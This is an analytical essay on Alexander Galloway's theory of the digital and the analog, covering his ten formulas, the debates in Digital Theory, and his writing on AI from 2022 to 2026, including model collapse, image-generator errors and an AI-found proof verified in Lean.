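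### The ten expressions

Galloway's fullest account of the terms is in *Digital Theory*, a short book he wrote with three other scholars (Fazi, Galloway and colleagues, 2025). They define the digital as mediation that uses discrete units, and the analog as mediation that uses continuous variation. They wanted a definition that did not depend on consumer electronics. They also reject what they call "analog chauvinism", the belief that the world is really continuous and the digital is a kind of illusion laid over it.

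Galloway's chapter is *A Brief History of Digital Philosophy in 10 Expressions*. A school called Digital Philosophy already exists, whose members, such as the physicist Edward Fredkin, claim that nature is discrete at its most fundamental level. Galloway thinks that they overreach, but he does not argue about physics. He wants to set out what people must accept before any digital claim makes sense, and he writes it down as short formulas. Three of them make up the core:

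- Digital identity, a/b: a thing is a relation between two units of the same kind.
- Digital difference, A = B: two different things are equal by some measure.
- Digital judgment, A > B: of any two symbols, one ranks above or before the other.

The chapter first discusses digital difference, using an example from the opening of Marx's *Capital*: 20 yards of linen = 1 coat. The two are hardly comparable as useful things, since nobody can wear 20 yards of linen. The equation works only for their exchange value, once someone has attached a quantity to each. The same goes for 7 + 5 = 12, where only the left side contains an operation.

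Galloway recalls that as a student he took Marx's equation of 20 yards of linen with one coat to describe a tailor making the coat out of that linen. But a coat needs only two or three yards. He now thinks the extra linen points to the labour that went into the coat, which is missing from the other side of the equation. He is sure that Marx intended the ambiguity, but his only evidence is the quantities.

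Galloway calls digital identity the general formula of the digital. It takes the form of a ratio: the number 4.5 is 9/2, the number 7 is 7/1, and the musical interval of a fourth is 4:3. Both terms must be of the same kind, a rule he takes from Euclid, so a ratio of apples to oranges is not allowed. Data types in programming follow a version of this rule. A language keeps whole numbers, text and true-or-false values apart, although the machine stores them all as numbers.

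Galloway leaves the more familiar formula A = A out of the core because it is older and broader than the digital. John Stuart Mill questioned even this formula, arguing that 1 = 1 could be false because one pound weight may differ slightly from another. The logician Gottlob Frege replied that Mill had confused arithmetic with its applications. Galloway calls Frege a digital philosopher for this reply, and considers Mill's objection typical of the analog side, which complains that no symbol fully captures a particular thing.

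#### The square root of 2

The fifth expression, "x is not a/b", marks a place where digital identity fails. Take a square with sides of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of its diagonal is 1 + 1 = 2, so the diagonal is √2. Galloway states without proof that no ratio of whole numbers equals this length, but the standard proof is short:

1. Suppose that √2 = a/b, with the fraction in its lowest terms.
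2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and a must be even too. Call it 2c.
3. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even as well.
4. But if a and b are both even, the fraction was not in its lowest terms. The supposition contradicts itself, so there is no such ratio.

The Greeks called irrational values *alogos*, "without ratio". Galloway makes the same point with π. When asked for its value, his digital philosopher can only answer "I don't know" or repeat the name "π", while his analog philosopher draws a circle and points at it.

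The example proves less than Galloway wants. He calls √2 a "nondigital value", but the sign "√2" is itself a discrete symbol, and a program can calculate with it exactly. He admits as much when he calls the proper name a powerful digital technology. The proof therefore shows a limit of ratios, not of the discrete units by which the book defines the digital. The drawn circle doesn't support his case either, because no pen draws a perfect one, so Mill's complaint about the pound weights applies to it too.

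#### Proportion and waves

Two formulas describe the analog, and at first they seem to conflict. In the first, A is incomparable with B, since every quality is unlike every other. The second, a/b ≡ c/d, expresses a likeness between two ratios. Galloway's example is a parent and child with big ears. If the parent's head is 24 centimetres high with ears of 8, and the child's is 18 with ears of 6, none of the measurements match, but both heads are three times as high as their ears. People notice the likeness more than the four numbers. A camera obscura, a dark chamber into which a small hole projects the scene outside, likewise changes the size of things but preserves their proportions.

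But digital identity depends on proportion too. The number 4.5 can be written as 9/2, 18/4 or 27/6, and to treat these as one number, a mathematician must already accept a likeness between the ratios, namely that they are equal. Galloway grants that the digital and the analog are entangled here, and describes the analog formula as two digital kernels that turn into something else. Proportion is therefore a poor test for telling analog from digital, though it may still describe how people perceive likeness.

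The eighth expression, A + A = A, describes addition without increase. Galloway gives the example of two equal waves, which form one wave of twice the height if they meet crest on crest and cancel if they meet crest on trough. Neither case leaves two waves, just as mixing two colours of paint gives one new colour. He concludes that adding a wave changes quality but not quantity.

This is a mistake, or at least a loose use of the formula. The height of the wave is a quantity, and it has doubled or vanished. The result is still one wave, but 7 + 5 also gives one number. One of Galloway's own footnotes contains a better example, which is digital. In his work on switching circuits, the engineer Claude Shannon wrote 1 + 1 = 1 because an open circuit in series with another open circuit is still an open circuit.

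#### A = A′ and "A is A"

The ninth expression comes from a second riddle in Marx, which is how profit can arise if people exchange things of equal value. Marx wrote the circuit of capital as M-C-M′. A capitalist spends money, say 100 pounds, on labour and materials, sells the resulting commodities and ends up with 110. The 110 pounds is both the original capital returned and a different sum. Galloway writes this as A = A′ and calls it dialectical, meaning that a thing keeps its identity by becoming different from itself.

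The three core formulas cannot explain the extra 10 pounds. A > B shows that 110 is more than 100, but not how one became the other. Galloway infers that capitalism does not follow from the digital, even though it uses digital technology, because money must pass through labour to grow. (He suggests, in passing, that data need a similar intermediate step to produce meaning, which bears on AI.) The inference depends on Marx's theory that labour is the only source of value. Most economists today reject that theory, and many would also reject the riddle, since a buyer and a seller can value the same thing differently and both gain.

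The last expression, "A is A", looks like the second, A = A. Galloway had introduced that one as a conservative principle, noting that Ayn Rand, the novelist of free-market individualism, titled the last part of *Atlas Shrugged* "A Is A". Now he finds a radical use for it. A person whom others keep sorting into categories can answer, in effect, "I am what I am", and so reject every other name. Galloway prefers "being whatever you are" to the "being of the same kind" that digital identity demands. This is again Laruelle's immanence, an identity without division. The formula itself doesn't distinguish Rand's use from the liberating one, and Galloway accepts the ambiguity.

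### Disagreements in *Digital Theory*

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, does not think that "A is A" escapes the digital, because thinking the tautology already makes a digital distinction. Her own chapter argues that all theory is digital, since the digital divides things into separate parts and theory does the same. In her account, theorists work by abstraction, cutting the world into separate concepts and then joining them together again, so theory is both "a blade" and "a glue". A poem can be digital in this sense, but she does not mean that nature is digital or that thinking is calculation.

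Galloway agrees that philosophy has been digital for most of its history, but he insists on exceptions such as Deleuze and Henri Bergson, who started from continuity. Fazi can reply that Bergson also wrote in words and concepts, and she would be right by Galloway's old standard of "only a generic difference." Galloway's narrower formulas avoid this objection because they require units of a common kind and a way to rank them, which not every distinction has. Fazi's claim that every theory is digital is hard to refute, but it makes the word less useful because it no longer distinguishes Bergson from Frege.

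Matthew Handelman and Leif Weatherby, who both work in German studies, disagree with Galloway for a different reason. They hold that the digital is itself dialectical, because a number in a computer is both a piece of data and an operation. They draw their evidence from the history of hardware. The Harvard machines the programmer Grace Hopper worked on in the 1940s kept data and commands physically apart. In the later design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, both travel by the same route and only the code tells them apart, so the same stored number can be a value to add or an instruction to carry out. Handelman and Weatherby call this a contradiction, and they think it explains how a machine that only shuffles symbols came to affect meaning throughout a culture.

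They also reject what they call the analytic conception of the digital, in which a computer merely unpacks what people put into it. They trace this conception to the Logical Positivists of 1920s Vienna and find it in Galloway, who equated the digital with analysis and the analog with synthesis in a 2020 blog post. They cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem against it, inferring that computation must borrow an axiom from outside. This does not follow. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, but a computer can still add 7 and 5 without any new axiom.

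Galloway replies that dialectics violates the law of noncontradiction, which the digital "militantly observes". There are digital computers and analog computers, he writes, but as a programmer he has never come across a dialectical data type. He concedes that computers are made of many materials and exist in a society full of conflict, and that in this larger sense one may speak of a digital dialectic. He had earlier placed the two closer together, in the excerpt on the analog, which lists the dialectic among digital technologies, next to the alphabet and the gene.

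Galloway seems to be right on the narrow question. A number with two uses is no more a contradiction than a word that can be a noun or a verb, because the processor uses the number in only one way at a time. Handelman and Weatherby themselves suspect that the dispute may be about terminology. But they have noticed that his definition leaves out machines that act on their own symbols. Its three formulas, identity, difference and judgment, describe only how symbols relate to one another, and a printed table of numbers satisfies all three.

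## The blog and the writing on AI, 2022 to 2026

Galloway also writes a blog on his website for what the journal boundary 2 called "brief notes on media and digital culture and theory". The journal republished one post online, the one on the word "data", from the Laruelle book. Handelman and Weatherby answered another post, from 2020, in *Digital Theory*.

Galloway (2022) also set out his fullest argument about AI on the blog, in *Normal Science*. He wrote it within weeks of the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as Coventry University's *Galloway’s three observations on AI saturation* (2022) summarised it on 23 December. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

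### The argument of "Normal Science"

The title comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described long periods of normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept. Occasionally they make observations that don't fit the framework, and eventually they replace it in a revolution, or "paradigm shift". Galloway suspected that AI marked a new phase of normal science, which he predicted would last "a decade or more", rather than the revolution some technology enthusiasts were describing.

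He thought scholars in the humanities had probably entered this phase already. They were returning to Marx, Hegel and literary formalism, and he saw real energy only in Black studies and queer theory. His own chapter in *Digital Theory*, which goes back to Marx and Euclid, fits the pattern. But he considered AI the stronger evidence, and examined it through a thought experiment in which ChatGPT writes every undergraduate essay, every programmer generates code with the assistant Copilot, and every designer uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. Galloway made three observations about this "categorical saturation": AI feeds on its own output, it fails at every scale, and it cannot tell true from false.

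### Feeding on its own output

Galloway compares saturated AI to "I Am Sitting in a Room", a piece by the American composer Alvin Lucier. Lucier recorded himself speaking, played the tape into the room, recorded the result, and repeated this until the room's resonance had drowned out the words. The artist Cory Arcangel did something similar digitally when he put "The Number of the Beast" through a compression algorithm 666 times. Galloway concludes that AI is "entropic because it's extractive", taking value out of the system and putting less and less back. The likely mechanism, described in Coventry University's summary, is that AI-generated content gets into the data that train later AI.

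A small calculation shows that the effect is real:

1. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, and fit a new bell curve to them using their average and their spread.
2. Draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit another curve to those, and so on.
3. Each fitted curve has, on average, 99/100 of the variance of the one before, because a sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one.
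4. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent of what it was.

Unusual values become rarer and rarer. Researchers call the corresponding effect in AI "model collapse".

But the calculation assumes that nobody keeps the original data. If half the numbers in every round come from the original curve, the variance stays, on average, within about 2 per cent of its starting value. AI developers can likewise keep human writing in the training data. They can also add information that was in neither the human writing nor the model's output. For example, they can test the programs a model writes and train the next model on those that pass. Lucier made no such corrections to his tape. In the four years after Galloway's post, the web filled with AI output and the models became much more capable.

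Self-feeding is therefore a danger for careless developers, but it is not inevitable. Galloway's claim may hold up better for culture than for training. If every designer starts from the same few models, their work could become more alike even as the models improve.

### Fingers, proofs and truth

Galloway calls the second problem "fractal failure", meaning that when AI fails, it fails at every scale, though he does not go through the scales. His main point is that its successes are not really true either, only probable, so he doubts that "true" or "false" applies to them at all. This makes it hard to see how AI could fail at truth, and he admits that "a failure" is not quite the right label, though he calls the failure "absolute" in the next paragraph.

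How a sentence is produced also does not determine whether it is true. A machine that prints symbols at random will occasionally print "7 + 5 = 12", which is correct.

Galloway uses "absolute" failure to mean that AI does not recognize its errors and that nobody can point them out to it. If Stable Diffusion draws a person with eight fingers on each hand, he writes, you cannot "tell" the network that hands typically have five. A human editor has to rework the data and retrain the network.

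The hand was a fair example in 2022, when image generators often got fingers wrong. Current models rarely do, and a user who spots a mistake can ask for a correction in ordinary language. This changes only that user's picture, and the next user starts with the same network. To that extent, Galloway is still right that a lasting correction usually requires more training. But even in 2022, more training did not require reworking the original data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly on people's rankings of different answers, which made it more likely to produce the kind they preferred.

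Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, warn critics of AI against reading too much into individual samples, a habit they call "the benchmark casuistry". Criticizing AI for drawing extra fingers is a good example, because the criticism gets weaker as the models improve. Galloway can drop this example and still claim that nothing in such a system can confirm or deny a statement.

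Mathematics provides a harder test of that claim. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture is about puzzles in which a player colours the points of a network, and each line between two points fixes which colour at one end goes with which at the other. In some of these puzzles a player can satisfy almost every line, and in others only a tiny share. The conjecture states that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It follows that even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

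The release that Aaronson described included a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof that passes this check is correct in the ordinary sense, regardless of the probabilities the model used to find it.

A defender of Galloway could reply that the network still has not certified its own work, because Lean is a separate, conventional program that applies fixed rules. (Neither this reply nor the next is Galloway's own.) The reply is correct, but human mathematicians also overlook their own mistakes and rely on referees and now on Lean. It also narrows the claim from AI in general to a network working alone. The narrower claim is stronger where no such checker exists, as with most undergraduate essays.

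The defender could add that solving a known problem is still normal science. Mathematicians had already posed the question and agreed on what would count as an answer, which is what Kuhn meant by a puzzle. This is a better reply, and it supports the prediction of a decade or more, but not the picture of AI as a signal decaying into noise. Aaronson also reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. Kuhn thought normal science was highly productive, and a phase that produces results like this one has little in common with Lucier's tape.

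The prediction cannot come true before the end of 2032, and it may be hard to judge even then. Galloway notes that a revolution can grow gradually and then seem to break all at once, so people living through one might take it for normal science. He is also somewhat hopeful, because he thinks that AI's output will reveal the conditions that make its knowledge possible, just as the hum of a room reveals the room's shape, and so indicate how people might get beyond it.

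Elsewhere in the post he sides with David Golumbia, a critic of computing who had spent years in software development on Wall Street, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Digital in the Humanities*. Golumbia had written that AI projects exist to spread "nihilism and despair" about human abilities, and Galloway comments, "He's right." But Galloway offers no evidence that the developers want this, and a company can make illustrators despair without intending to.

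### Stolen value

Galloway was less gloomy in *Alexander Galloway with Andrew Woolbright* (Galloway and Woolbright, 2023), an interview with an artist for the Brooklyn Rail. He was still "soured and grumpy about AI" because people who discussed it left out labour and unpaid value, but he thought it might begin a new era of amateur creation. The results would be trashy, weird and full of remixes, which he thought was often "the best stuff".

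Later in the same interview he predicted that AI would mostly produce "bland, middle-brow culture" that most people would find very easy to spot. He may be right about the blandness, since the tools are dull by default, though amateurs could still do odd things with them. His claim that it would be easy to spot is doubtful, because people don't count the AI pictures they mistake for human work.

His main complaint was economic. He said that the public had made the training data over twenty years, as pictures, websites and emails, and that it was "all stolen". Poorly paid moderators then cleaned it up. He argued that Google and Microsoft would have done without the public's work if they could have. He suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that people who use ChatGPT are at best "clawing back some meager scrap of value" that was originally theirs.

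Galloway's complaint is about who gets paid. It does not depend on the word "stolen", which is not quite right because authors still have their texts after a company has copied them. Developers have since come to rely more on data that models generate, but those models learned from human writing, so the data still derives from the work of the people he has in mind. His idea of clawing value back fits less well with "Normal Science", where he had described AI as giving back less and less.

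This account of AI resembles what he now thinks happened to the internet. He told Woolbright that the age of protocol had "basically ended", or at least dramatically receded, since about 2005 or 2008. Much of what people do online now takes place on platforms that companies own. An email travels by open protocols, whereas a direct message on a social network stays inside one company's system. Galloway calls such platforms a form of privatisation, in which companies take what people own or share and then charge them rent to use it. This view considerably revises *Protocol*, which had largely set aside the question of who decides what people may communicate. That question becomes much more important if a company controls the whole platform.

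### Predicting the past

Galloway covers related ground in *Big Bro*, a review of *Discriminating Data* (2021) by the media theorist Wendy Chun. He explains that Chun traces correlation and linear regression, two basic tools of data science, to the British eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson. She argues that when correlation works, it makes the future coincide with a carefully selected past. Galloway likes how she puts this: data science predicts the past.

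The argument is convincing for systems that sort people, but less so for systems that produce new work. A firm that ranks applicants by how closely they resemble its past hires will tend to repeat its old preferences. The model behind the Unique Games proof learned from existing mathematics, but if Moshkovitz is right that the construction is new, the model could not have copied it.

Galloway is less sure about Chun's remedy. She hopes that attention to difference, particularly the experience of marginalised people, can counter the pressure to conform. But she also describes how data systems divide people by their differences, and how technology companies made rebellion part of their own image. Galloway therefore asks how to tell good difference from bad. He thinks she relies too heavily on an older story in which outsiders resist an oppressive norm, even though she shows how companies adopted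 it.

He had a different disagreement with Katherine Bode, a literary scholar who works with data and digital collections. Their conversation, *#NOTALLDIGITALHUMANITIES* (Bode and Galloway, 2025), took place in May 2022, before ChatGPT, and appeared in December 2025. They hardly mention AI, but they discuss what people learn by having a computer process texts, a question that also matters for AI.

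Galloway accepts that counting the words in *Moby-Dick* can reveal something new about the novel, but objects that it reveals nothing new about counting. He wants critics to study the measuring device as well as its results. He makes a similar demand of AI in "Normal Science", where he complains that it deals with visible material and leaves out the conditions behind it. Bode agrees that critics should study the device, but thinks Galloway underrates the effect of measurement. In her view, counting the word "whale" changes *Moby-Dick* because it gives the text a new form. If she is right, processing a text can add something to it, and extraction is only part of what AI does with human writing.

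### AI and meaning in *Digital Theory*

Galloway returned to AI in his chapter for Fazi and colleagues, where he asks how data could produce meaning. He writes that Silicon Valley's answer is to "calculate averages at great scale", but argues that digital data can generate meaning only through a circuit of interactions with something nondigital. He bases this circuit on Marx's, from money through labour to more money, which he rewrites as D-A-D′, from digital to analog and back to digital.

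"Averages" is a poor description of a language model, which estimates what is likely to come next in a particular context. An average of all existing proofs would not be a proof. The idea of a circuit is more promising, but Galloway does not identify what plays the part of labour in it. The people in the 2023 interview are obvious candidates, since they write the texts and clean the data, and others read the results. But then existing language models already belong to such a circuit, and his argument would establish that they depend on people, not that their output is meaningless. Galloway also mentions the possibility of building dialectics into the digital itself, a hybrid he calls "perhaps impossible and most certainly horrific".

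In the book's joint introduction, Fazi, Galloway, Handelman and Weatherby criticize other critics of AI. They object to the "antihype" position and to constant appeals to the body because they think both share the old assumption that the analog is more real than the digital. They consider this a dead end, arguing that critics who do not take the formal and rational side of the digital seriously cannot counter the dangers of its capitalist form. They also say that poetry and nature will not save anyone.

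The apparent change since 2022, when Galloway doubted that AI's hum could "nourish the soul" and agreed with Golumbia about despair, is mostly one of tone. The introduction is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because four people signed it and they state that they do not fully agree about the digital or the analog. The two texts are also closer than they seem. In "Normal Science", Galloway objected that AI rests on "empirical and aesthetic axioms" and has no means of judging truth. In *Digital Theory* he puts empiricism on the analog side. By his own later terms, he had criticised AI for being too analog, which does not suggest nostalgia for the analog.

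The "dangers" in the introduction are those of capitalism. Galloway does not discuss alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), the risk of human extinction, or the regulation of AI in the introduction, in his own chapter, in "Normal Science", or in the 2023 interview.

The four authors also discussed the book on the podcast Disintegrator. Audible's *The Cut* sums up their shared claim as the idea that digitality is "a condition for thinking as such". Galloway doesn't go that far in his own chapter, where he insists that some thinking is not digital.

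Weatherby is much more willing than Galloway to find meaning in what language models produce. In *Language Machines* (2025), he argues that meaning arises from the relations among signs, and that a model can learn these relations from text. He rejects what he calls "remainder humanism", the habit of defining humans by what machines cannot yet do. He and Handelman write in their chapter of *Digital Theory* that the digital covers all possible meaning, "in so far as meaning is based on signs (and no further)". Galloway accepts part of this. He told Bode that the digital fits "quite well" into structuralism, the tradition Weatherby draws on, which treats language as a system of differences.

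Galloway and Weatherby disagree about whether such a system is enough. Galloway's comparison with money cannot settle the question because it rests on an assumption Weatherby rejects, that meaning must enter signs from outside, as value enters money from labour. Weatherby's account also doesn't cover everything Galloway was asking about in 2022. The relations among words may explain what "the kitchen is on fire" means, but finding out whether it is true requires a person or a sensor, such as a smoke detector, to check the kitchen.
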